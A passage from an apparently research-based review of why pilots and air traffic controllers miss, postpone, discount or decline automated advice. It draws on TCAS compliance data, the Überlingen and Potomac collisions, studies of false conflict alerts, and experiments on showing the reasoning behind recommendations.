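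Some crews decline advice before it is given. Michalski and Drozdowski note that pilots on parallel approaches sometimes switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, so that they won't receive instructions to avoid an aircraft they are watching.

### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

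The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept going after the controller repeated the instruction. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the advisory, and the cockpit recording captured the copilot pointing out that it was to climb. The crew had to choose between TCAS and a controller who was speaking to them directly, and the rules at the time did not make it clear enough which to follow. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised either crew, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instructions.

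The Tupolev's crew therefore had a reason to decline the advisory, but acting on it defeated the coordination between the two TCAS units, because the Boeing's crew was descending on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. Refusing a resolution advisory can make another crew's correct response dangerous. Rejecting a recommended airport seldom creates this kind of risk for anyone else.

After the accident, international rules made clear that pilots should follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. Crews have only a few seconds to apply that rule, so researchers tried rehearsing the conflict. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes a program that linked a flight simulator to simulated air traffic control and gave pilots conflicting information from TCAS and the controller. After the training, pilots complied with TCAS more often in these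 conflicts. Pilots had previously reported both disagreeing with TCAS and being confused about what it was advising. If training can change their response, some apparent disagreements probably came from misunderstanding the advice rather than from having better information.

### Letting the autopilot obey

Amy Pritchett, who had studied refusals with Hansman in the 1990s, later tested airline pilots in a simulator with a full version of TCAS. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) had the pilots fly in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth, directed by an air traffic controller. They urged the pilots to use their best judgment, which left them free to refuse the system's advice.

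Pritchett and Fleming report that the pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, and complied fully in 68 percent of the runs. The lapses must therefore have been short or confined to a few runs. These figures are not directly comparable with the radar results, which use different definitions, and pilots in a collision avoidance experiment may be more prepared for an advisory than a crew on an ordinary flight. Changing the traffic display did not significantly affect compliance, but a training program improved it.

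Some newer aircraft can fly the advisory automatically. This should solve the problem if crews fail to comply because they miss advisories, react slowly or handle the aircraft badly. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports a simulator study in which automatic execution appeared to improve compliance overall, but pilots switched it off in some of the same situations where crews had historically failed to comply by hand.

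Switching off the autopilot function that carries out advisories is some of the best evidence that pilots decline them deliberately. A pilot who has not noticed an advisory, or has put off responding to it, will let the autopilot carry it out. A pilot who switches the function off must at least know that the aircraft is doing something unwanted, but may not have a good reason for declining the advisory.

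Crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to pass through the other aircraft's altitude to get clear of it, were a particular difficulty. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution increased full compliance in general but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance with these advisories. A pilot might well object to a maneuver that seems to lead toward the other aircraft. In a 2009 incident report quoted by Cleveland, one pilot asked, "Descending into an airplane that is clearly descending?" and thought that TCAS had plainly given the wrong guidance.

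Automatic execution also leaves the crew with decisions to make. After the maneuver, the autopilot may enter a mode that does not return the aircraft to its assigned altitude. The pilots have to notice and correct this, so they have to keep thinking about the traffic and the clearance even when the autopilot flies the maneuver.

### Advice that fits the operator's own method

Operators may also reject workable advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this with 16 professional air traffic controllers in an experiment published in 2016. They first recorded how each controller resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. The controllers later worked on disguised versions of the same traffic, with recommendations that appeared to come from an automated system.

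Some recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solution. Others came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. Both kinds were presented as automated advice, so general distrust of automation cannot explain the difference.

A controller may prefer a familiar method because it is easier to check and to combine with plans for other aircraft, so a refusal does not show that the advice was worse. Similarly, a captain who looks first for the longest runway might turn down a suitable airport because the tool ranks a short flight first.

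Pritchett and Hansman had found signs of the same problem in collision avoidance. In an earlier experiment on parallel approaches, participants did not follow a modified TCAS in 40 percent of the approaches, and the aircraft came too close more often when they did not follow it. The participants seemed to use their own criteria for when to react and which way to go, which did not always work well.

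The 1997 study tested whether people's agreement with an alert depended on how well it matched what they saw on the display. It had only 12 participants, none of them airline pilots. Three were flight instructors, six had some flying experience and three were students with none. They watched an aircraft on the parallel approach and indicated when it was veering toward them.

The alerts used one of two criteria. The first was a fixed buffer zone between the approaches, which matched how people had reacted in earlier experiments. The second, developed at MIT, was better at preventing collisions but less intuitive, and its shape on the display changed every second. Each person completed 36 runs, which combined three displays (one for each criterion and one with neither), three alert conditions (one for each criterion and one without alerts) and four traffic scenarios.

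Without alerts, people's reactions followed whichever criterion the display showed. When the alerts used the buffer zone, people reacted significantly closer to the time of the alert if the display showed either criterion than if it showed neither. When the alerts used the MIT criterion, reactions were closest to the alert if the display showed that criterion and furthest from it if the display showed the buffer zone, but they varied too much for this pattern to be statistically significant. The experiment suggests that people are slower to accept advice based on a different rule from the one they are using, but it is weak evidence about airline crews.

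### Whether the reasons hold up

Pilots may be honestly mistaken about why they refused an advisory. In the United States, seeing the other aircraft is an accepted reason to refuse, whereas missing or misunderstanding an advisory is an error. A pilot who reacted too late may remember the sighting as the reason, even though it came afterwards. The 1993 questionnaire can show that pilots regard many of their refusals as intentional, but not that each reason came before the decision. Evidence from the time, such as the copilot's words at Überlingen or a pilot's decision to switch off automatic execution, is stronger.

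A pilot who did see an aircraft may have seen the wrong one. TCAS measures distance well but direction poorly. Cleveland gives a standard deviation of 5 degrees for its direction estimates and a maximum error of 15 degrees. At 3 nautical miles, a 5-degree error puts the symbol on the display about a quarter of a mile to one side of the real aircraft, and a 15-degree error puts it about 0.8 miles to one side. In busy airspace, a pilot who uses the display to search the sky could mistake another aircraft near the expected spot for the one in the advisory, conclude that it is no threat, and refuse the advisory.

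People can give wrong directions too. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. The American exception requires a definite sighting of the aircraft that caused the advisory, but a pilot who has identified the wrong aircraft may feel as certain as one who has identified the right one.

If pilots had good reasons for refusing advice, they should also refuse mainly when complying would do little good, but Londner and Moss's simulations suggest otherwise. They simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters between two aircraft, using different assumptions about how often pilots respond. In one version, pilots had the same 66 percent chance of responding to every climb or descend advisory. Another used the radar data to estimate the chance for each encounter from features such as the aircraft's vertical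 speed and whether it had to reverse direction.

The second version produced a higher collision risk, although the average chance of a response was the same. On average, responding reduced the risk more in encounters where pilots were less likely to respond. For example, a crew descending toward another aircraft may be least inclined to follow the instruction it needs most, which is to climb. But the estimates came from mostly safe encounters, in which pilots often had little reason to respond. The same pilots might behave differently when they could see that a collision was close.

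A few encounters in the European data were close. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at cases in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically after a single advisory. In the 17 cases where the crew did not respond to a climb advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 297 feet apart vertically, and in one case only 24 feet. In the two cases where the crew followed it, the average was 625 feet. Two cases are too few for a reliable comparison, but some of the 17 crews that did not respond left very little room for error, whatever their reasons.

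## Unnoticed or declined: what records of ignored alerts can show

To find out why a crew ignored a recommendation, investigators need to know where the pilots looked, whether they heard the chime, how long they took to respond and what they had come to expect from the system. The four explanations predict different answers to these questions.

| Explanation | Gaze | Brain response to the alert sound | Response time | Effect of past false alarms |
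|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Does not settle on the message | Weak at the stage linked to attention | No response, or a late one after a chance look | None |
| Put off | Settles on the message, then moves to another task | Normal | Late, often when the other task ends | Little |
| Discounted | A brief look or none, and no check of the evidence | Possibly weak, because the sound no longer matters to the pilot | Slow or absent, even when the alert is true | Strong |
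| Declined | Moves from the message to the evidence for and against it | Normal | Can be quick, if the pilot rejects the advice openly | Little, because the decision depends on this message |

Not noticing an alert and discounting it are the hardest to tell apart. A pilot who has learned to expect false alarms may stop looking when a chime sounds, and eye-tracking data would then look much the same as if the pilot had never heard it. Researchers can clearly separate the two only by measuring how past false alarms affect pilots' responses, which takes many alerts. A single incident cannot show that the pilot would have responded to a more accurate system.

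Records of real operations also include cases that fit none of the four explanations, such as when an operator has solved the problem before the alert sounds and so has no reason to respond.

### Controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers' radar displays give a conflict alert when two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in data on 495 of these alerts from American centers that handle cruising traffic. They used the aircraft's tracks to decide whether each alert was true and whether the controller had responded by changing an aircraft's path. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent. (An earlier version for a conference, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts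 and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and gives 497 alerts, 47 percent of them false.)

Centers with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly, as they would if there were a cry-wolf effect. The conference version also found no link between the false alert rate and how often aircraft came too close to each other.

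A count of alerts without a response can mislead unless it separates true alerts from false ones. Suppose two centers each receive 100 alerts, of which 28 are false at the first and 58 at the second. If controllers at both centers act on every true alert and leave every false one alone, the second center will have about twice as many alerts without a response, even though its controllers ignored none that mattered.

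Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic itself, so false alerts were less likely to mislead them. When a conflict between two aircraft was hard to visualize, however, controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less. They may have found these alerts harder to check against their own view of the traffic.

The study does not rule out a cry-wolf effect at higher false alert rates, because even at the worst center about 42 percent of alerts were true. In Manzey and colleagues' laboratory experiments, busy participants who could check alarms mostly ignored them only when 10 percent were true. Comparing a handful of centers is also a weak test, since they differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. The tracks show only what the aircraft did, so a controller who read an alert and rightly judged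 that the aircraft would pass safely looks the same as one who never saw it.

### Alerts that drew no response

Radio recordings capture warnings that the tracks leave out because the aircraft's path did not change. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched recordings to 607 conflict alerts at American facilities. For each alert, their analysts listened to the five minutes before and after for any exchange with the aircraft involved. Controllers did not respond to 311 of the alerts, or just over half. The share was 62 percent at centers handling cruising traffic and 44 percent at facilities near airports.

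A year later, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, gave these same percentages as estimates of how many alerts were unnecessary. Ruskin and colleagues also cite them as the figures for alerts that required no action. Counting these alerts as unnecessary assumes that controllers were right whenever they did nothing. The outcomes support the assumption, since none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. But the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500, because a sample of that size could easily miss a rare lapse.

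Allendoerfer and colleagues list several reasons why a controller might not respond:

- The flight had a special status, such as a military exercise or a helicopter route arranged in advance. This applied to 52 percent of the aircraft involved in conflict alerts in the centers for cruising traffic, and 43 percent near airports.
- The controller assessed the situation and decided that it needed no response.
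- The pilot was still talking to the previous controller or had already moved to the next one.
- The controller did not see or hear the alert.

The recordings cannot show how many cases belong under each reason. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell what a controller knew when the alert began. They also had no record of controllers talking face to face.

The length of an alert can at least show when it ended too soon for a response to be the cause. Controllers and pilots take about 11 seconds on average to exchange a message about a maneuver, and an aircraft on approach needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. An alert that disappears in less than about 20 seconds therefore ended for another reason. In the centers for cruising traffic, 31 percent of conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. Near airports, 36 percent of those with usable timings lasted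 15 seconds or less. In these cases, the aircraft were never going to get too close or the controller had already acted.

Of the 394 aircraft that received a response, 67 percent received it before the alert. When the first response was a traffic warning that came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds. Unlike the slow responses in the drone experiment, this delay does not suggest distrust, because controllers often wait to see how a conflict develops before they disturb either flight. They were faster in the three cases where the first response was an instruction that clearly addressed the conflict, with a median delay of about four seconds.

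Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were nuisances. The range matches a simple calculation that adds the alerts without a response to those where the controller had already acted:

- Near airports: 44 percent, plus 67 percent of the remaining 56 percent, gives about 81 percent.
- In the centers for cruising traffic: 62 percent, plus 67 percent of the remaining 38 percent, gives about 87 percent.

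This definition counts an alert as a nuisance if it told controllers something they already knew, even if the danger was real, so it gives a much higher figure than the 45 percent that Wickens and colleagues classified as false. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, partly because such alerts might desensitize controllers. Wickens and colleagues found no such effect on responses to true alerts, so they saw no need for major changes to how the system detects conflicts. Their study is the better evidence on desensitization, because Allendoerfer and colleagues did not test whether controllers with more nuisance alerts responded worse. But nuisance alerts can still interrupt controllers who trust the system.

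### When almost every alert is false

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) covers a far less accurate system in West Africa. Three experienced controllers reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded in the region's upper airspace from January to November 2023 and found that only two were valid. The paper gives the false alert rate as 99.99 percent, but 313 out of 315 is 99.4 percent.

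Most of the false alerts came from a fault in how the system combined radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast themselves. The system sometimes showed one aircraft as two, then warned that the aircraft was about to collide with its duplicate. This happened 229 times, and another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. The remaining 55 false alerts involved two real aircraft that were safely apart. Diack and colleagues blame many of these on controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace.

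The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they usually analyzed a false alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many. Most controllers still checked despite the system's poor record, but it gave only about one alert a day across the whole airspace, so checking took little time. This fits the laboratory finding that people keep checking unreliable alarms when they have time.

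A controller who suppresses an alert may sometimes be declining it for a reason, even though suppression looks like a clear case of discounting. Controllers knew that closing a flight record early could trigger a false alert, so one who had just done this had a specific reason to dismiss the next alert. The survey covered usual habits and did not record responses to individual alerts. The study also recorded no incidents and only two true alerts in 11 months, which were too few to test whether controllers were slower to respond to real danger.

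### The brain's response to a missed alarm

The P300 is a brain signal that shows up as a rise in voltage on the scalp, usually 300 to 600 milliseconds after a sound the person is listening for. It is linked to attention and to recognizing that the sound matters. An earlier signal, the N100, reflects the first stages of hearing.

Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, recorded both signals in 15 male students, none of them described as pilots. The students watched clips of a landing display that lasted 2 to 4.5 seconds and decided whether the aircraft could land. In easy trials, they only had to check that two moving markers were near the center. In hard trials, they also had to account for heading, compass error and wind, which changed how far from the center the markers could be. Each clip included a tone,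 and one tone in five was a slightly higher-pitched "alarm" that the students had to report after making their landing decision. In a later session, they ignored the landing display and only listened for the alarms.

| Task | Alarms missed | Average P300 after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only | 3.0% | 6.08 microvolts |
| Easy landing decisions | 21.7% | 1.62 microvolts |
| Hard landing decisions | 31.9% | −0.76 microvolts |

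The P300 shrank as the students missed more alarms, while the N100 did not change significantly. The sounds therefore seem to have reached the early stages of hearing but received less attention afterwards. False alarms stayed at about 3 to 4 percent in both landing conditions, which suggests that the students had not just become more reluctant to press the button. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that pilots fail to react to some alarms involuntarily, because their attention is limited.

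The experiment supports this conclusion for groups of people but cannot classify individual missed alarms. Each P300 figure is an average over all the alarms in a condition, including those the students reported, and the researchers did not compare responses to missed and detected alarms. Students who missed more alarms tended to have a smaller P300 in the easy trials (a correlation of −0.79). In the hard trials the correlation was weaker (−0.45) and not statistically significant.

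A weak P300 also does not prove that a person failed to hear an alarm. The signal partly reflects how much mental capacity a person gives to an event that matters, and Giraudet and colleagues accept that the students may have unintentionally prioritized the landing task. A pilot who had learned to treat an alarm as meaningless might show the same weak response. To distinguish that pilot from one who did not hear the alarm, an experiment would have to vary the alarm's past accuracy as well as the workload.

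The method would be hard to use in a working cockpit. Each student heard about 40 alarms in each landing condition, and averaging that many recordings cuts random noise to about a sixth of that in a single recording. A real alarm may sound only once in a flight. The students also sat in a dim, quiet room with their forearms still, while pilots move and talk. The two tones were only 50 hertz apart, much closer than a cockpit alarm is to ordinary background noise, so some students may have heard a tone without recognizing it as the alarm. In a simulator, where researchers can repeat alarms, they could still use the P300 to learn which kinds of workload make pilots less likely to take in an alarm.

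### The Washington collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, just short of Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes alerts in both the control tower and the airliner's cockpit, and shows how much uncertainty remains even after a thorough investigation.

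The tower's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was talking to another helicopter. About six seconds later, with the alert still audible, he asked the Army crew whether they had the airliner in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked most of the instruction. The crew said they had an aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and he agreed.

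The controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, jobs that the tower could have split between two people. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, including five helicopters. His radio calls had risen from an average of 4.5 a minute in earlier periods to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes. In the last two minutes, he spent 60 percent of his time talking to pilots or listening to them.

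The controller responded to the conflict, but inadequately. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend, could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. The controller remembered noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic, so it is unclear how much the automated alert prompted him to speak.

Two other people in the tower were responsible for watching the traffic. The assistant controller recalled hearing the alert and the controller's question while writing notes about helicopters. The supervisor did not remember the alert, and the NTSB thinks he was probably less vigilant after more than two hours in the position. But he may have heard the alert and forgotten it, since his memory of the traffic was generally poor. For example, he recalled that the tower had been working only one helicopter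 at a time.

Conflict alerts were common in this tower. In the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, though the same alert sometimes sounded during more than one transmission. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts. The alerts looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Wilson (2026) listed desensitization as a concern in a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

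This history makes a cry-wolf effect possible, but the timing gives little support for one. The controller spoke within six seconds and spent part of that time finishing another exchange. The NTSB recommended alerts that show how severe each conflict is, which it expects to speed up responses to the most serious conflicts. It did not include desensitization in the probable cause.

The tower record has a clearer example of a postponed warning. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner but didn't warn the airliner's crew about the helicopter. He told investigators that he had intended to warn them later, and had expected the airliner to land before the two aircraft met. Other radio calls came first. The recordings show that he never gave the warning, but the evidence that he had postponed it comes only from his interview.

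In the airliner, TCAS announced "Traffic. Traffic." 19 seconds before the collision. The system does not give resolution advisories so close to the ground, and the crew had been trained not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. The voice recorder captured no discussion of the advisory, but the airline did not require a standard callout in response to one.

Both pilots were busy. The captain was hand-flying a turn onto the final approach at about 450 feet. The first officer was monitoring the turn and descent and had to watch an airplane taking off on a crossing runway. If the first officer had looked at the traffic display, it would probably have shown an aircraft one nautical mile ahead and 200 feet below. For about nine seconds after the advisory, the helicopter's lights were nearly impossible to tell from the city lights behind it. The pilots could also hear the controller's side of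 the radio exchange, which might have reassured them that the helicopter's crew had seen them.

The crew may have missed the advisory, delayed responding until the turn was complete, looked for the traffic without seeing it, or decided from the radio calls that there was no threat. The NTSB could not determine how aware they were of the calls or of their own part in the conflict. They probably saw the helicopter only about one second before impact, when the flight data show a sharp pull on the controls.

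The helicopter crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them of the airliner 48 seconds before the collision. Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound. The NTSB concluded that the crew could not have heard an audible alert from the app over the noise of the helicopter. The equipment is enough to show that they would have missed an audible warning, whatever they thought of the app.

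### Measurements that would settle a case

Researchers can use radar tracks to test for a cry-wolf effect across many alerts if they first separate true alerts from false ones. The tracks cannot show whether someone missed or declined a particular alert, and the European data on TCAS compliance have the same limitation. Voice recordings can identify a refusal or a postponement only when the operator mentions it, because silence is consistent with all four explanations.

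For the captain who receives a diversion recommendation during a radio call, investigators would need several records on the same clock:

1. **The message.** The tablet would log when the text appeared, how long it stayed, and whether any sound reached the pilots' headsets.
2. **Gaze.** An eye tracker would show whether the captain's eyes rested on the text long enough to read it, and whether they then moved to the airport data or the weather.
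3. **Other tasks.** Radio, voice and control recordings would show what the captain was doing when the message arrived and when that task ended.
4. **Memory.** An interviewer would ask the captain soon afterwards what messages had appeared and what the captain had planned to do about them, before mentioning the recommendation.

If the captain never looked at the text, did not remember it and had no chime to hear, the captain almost certainly did not notice it. If the captain looked at it for a long time, said "after this call" and never came back to it, that would suggest the captain had postponed it. A captain who read the message, checked the proposed airport and remarked that it would be full of other flights had declined the advice for a reason. Gaze records alone would not show whether the captain had noticed the message, because people can look straight at something without taking it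 in.

To show that crews discount the tool's advice because of its past errors, researchers would still need a comparison. They could have some crews use an accurate version of the tool and similar crews use a version with frequent errors, then give both groups the same correct recommendation at the same point in a simulated descent. If the second group responded less often or checked the recommendation less carefully, its experience of those errors would be the likely cause. On real flights, the tool could log each crew's responses over many recommendations and whether each recommendation later proved sound.

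A button for rejecting a recommendation could also offer a few reasons, such as "airport too busy" or "already considered." This would record some refusals as they happened, though a captain in a hurry might press whichever reason was closest.

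## The case for showing the reasoning behind a recommendation

A captain who sees only "Divert to B" can either compare the airports from scratch or rely on the tool's track record. If the message includes reasons, the captain can also check whether they leave out anything important. For example, a captain who has heard several other crews ask to land at B, and sees that the advice is based only on fuel, runway and weather, knows that it may be wrong because it doesn't account for traffic. A captain who knows of no problem with B can accept the advice based on the reasons given, which is faster than redoing the comparison.

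This is the strongest argument for transparency, which means showing what an automated system is doing or advising, why, and what it expects to happen next. If the argument is right, people who see a system's reasons should accept more of its correct advice and reject more of its wrong advice. Experiments support the first prediction much better than the second.

### Goal, rationale and projected outcome

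*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency. Eight used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The SAT model sorts the information a system can give about itself into three levels, shown here with a made-up diversion message.

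| Level | What the system shows | What the tablet displays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | What it proposes and what it is trying to achieve | "Divert to B. Aim: land before fuel reserves are needed." |
| 2. Rationale | Why it proposes this | "Crosswind here will exceed limits in 10 minutes. B is within limits and has the longest runway in range. Checked: fuel, runway, weather." |
| 3. Projected outcome | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Divert now: land with 45 minutes of fuel. Divert after a failed approach here: 20 minutes, below the 30-minute reserve. Wind forecast uncertain." |

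The levels are cumulative, so a Level 3 display shows all three texts. Level 1 gives the captain almost nothing to check. Level 2 lists what the tool checked, so the captain can notice that traffic is missing from the list. Level 3 adds the downside of waiting.

The model alone is not enough to design the display. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review that found researchers disagreed about which information belongs at each level. Two experiments comparing "Level 1" with "Level 3" may therefore have tested quite different displays.

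### Choosing between two vehicles

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia, who have used versions of the same task in a series of experiments. Participants choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from a program called the Recommender. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave the task to 131 undergraduates in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024).

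Each vehicle had scores for how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Percentages showed how much each score counted for that mission. Map symbols marked conditions, such as rain, that changed a vehicle's scores if they lay on its path. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the Recommender's choice or take the other vehicle. The Recommender was right on 75 percent of missions, and the students knew it made mistakes.

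Every student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one. The basic display, roughly SAT Level 1, showed how much weight the Recommender gave each score. The fuller display, which covered all three levels, showed which vehicle the Recommender rated best on each score, which conditions it had factored in and how much it had added or subtracted for them. If the Recommender had not factored in the rain, its graph had no rain symbol. Students could catch the error by comparing the graph with the map, much as a captain could notice that a diversion tool had left out traffic.

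About half of the students also saw a label stating how confident the Recommender was. These are the results for the 64 who did not:

| Measure | Basic display | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

With 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones, these rates give about 82 correct choices per 100 missions with the basic display and between 86 and 87 with the display that showed reasons. Nearly all of the gain came from students accepting right recommendations more often. They followed about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

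In training, the same students had chosen correctly 84 percent of the time without advice. Advice with the basic display therefore seems to have added little to their judgment, especially since they were still learning the task when they worked unaided.

The reasons helped the students tell right advice from wrong. With reasons, they accepted 91 percent of the right advice, compared with 85 percent without. If they had only become readier to accept advice, the standard assumptions of signal detection theory imply that they would also have accepted about 39 percent of the wrong advice, up from 28 percent. They actually accepted 27 percent, so the benefit came from accepting more of the right advice while rejecting about as much of the wrong advice as they did without reasons.

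It is harder to explain why participants did not catch more errors, since the evidence was on the screen and their correct decisions took less than half the time allowed. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people may not examine the reasons closely enough to test the advice. They cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often. A neat graph beside a bad recommendation may make the recommendation look better supported than it is.

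### Checking less, at higher stakes

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier version of the task that used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but were penalized each time they used it.

When more was at stake, people verified the advice more often, were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, and reported a higher workload. Showing more reasons did not make decisions more accurate or affect workload, but people used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on the risky decisions.

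Showing the reasons saved people effort without reducing their accuracy, which is an advantage for someone with other work to do. But people got better at catching bad advice because they had money at risk, not because they saw the reasons. Saving effort could also be dangerous outside the laboratory, depending on which checks people skip. A captain who finds the tool's reasons convincing might not ask the controller how busy B is, even though asking could be the only way to discover the problem.

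Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) studied a task closer to the captain's in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Airline pilots acted as ground operators and checked a planner's recommended diversions for aircraft that could not land at their destinations. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, these pilots also verified the plans less when transparency was greater. The pilots were not flying at the time, so the experiment shows how they judge diversion advice when doing so is their main job.

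### Letting people ask for the reasons

A designer who worries about clutter could hide the reasons behind a button. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was now right 80 percent of the time. Opening the reasons caused no delay and little clutter.

The students opened the reasons on 41 percent of missions, and 33 of the 161 students never did. In the first experiment, they tended to open them for missions they had rated as harder, with an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the others. They opened them on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than always or never seeing the reasons. If captains behave the same way, they would often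 not press a "why?" button, even when the risk is high.

Unlike the earlier research, the same experiments showed no significant improvement in the students' overall ability to tell right advice from wrong when the reasons were always visible. In the second experiment, visible reasons helped in the last block of missions but not in the first, which suggests that people need practice before they can use the extra information.

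Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, participants who saw the reasons accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and had a lower workload. Showing the reasons did not reliably make them reject wrong advice more often, and it made them more inclined to agree in general.

*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that showing reasons improved accuracy for people with good attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions, but not for people with less of it. Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust didn't match the advice's reliability were no more accurate after getting a message to slow down and check the display.

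### Saying how sure the system is

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw a label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" advice was right 90 percent of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60 percent. These labels made a much sharper division than Wickens and Colcombe's graded alerts, which carried little more information than simple alerts.

| Recommender's confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
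|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

The students clearly used the labels, but they did no better overall than students without labels, because their gains on one kind of advice were offset by losses on the other. The losses came on the rare occasions when the Recommender gave wrong advice with high confidence, which is also when a crew most needs to object.

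Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the experiments in which graded alarms did better gave people a second task. Someone with no time to check the advice may rely more on a label. They also describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing level of confidence were less likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. However, the low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good rule. Many pilots said they did this, which meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right.

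### Why the reviews disagree

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) gives the most favorable summary of the evidence. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, lists the meta-analysis's main results as effect sizes. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.8 large.

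| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |

Errors fell in both situations, but the drop when the automation failed was less than half the drop when it worked. As in the vehicle experiments, reasons mainly helped people use good advice. Dependence also increased most when the automation failed, which is when people should not depend on it.

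Van de Merwe and colleagues found a trend in favor of transparency but gave no average effect, because many of the experiments reported too few statistics to combine. In six of the 17 experiments, people responded to a system's proposals, as a captain does with a diversion tool. Of these, three of the four that measured accuracy found an improvement, and the reviewers credit transparency with helping people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. Workload did not rise in any of the six. Response times went up in one, down in two and stayed the same in another. When people only watched an automated system at work, transparency had no clear benefit.

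Only four of the 17 experiments used experts, and two of those four tested ordinary car drivers. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

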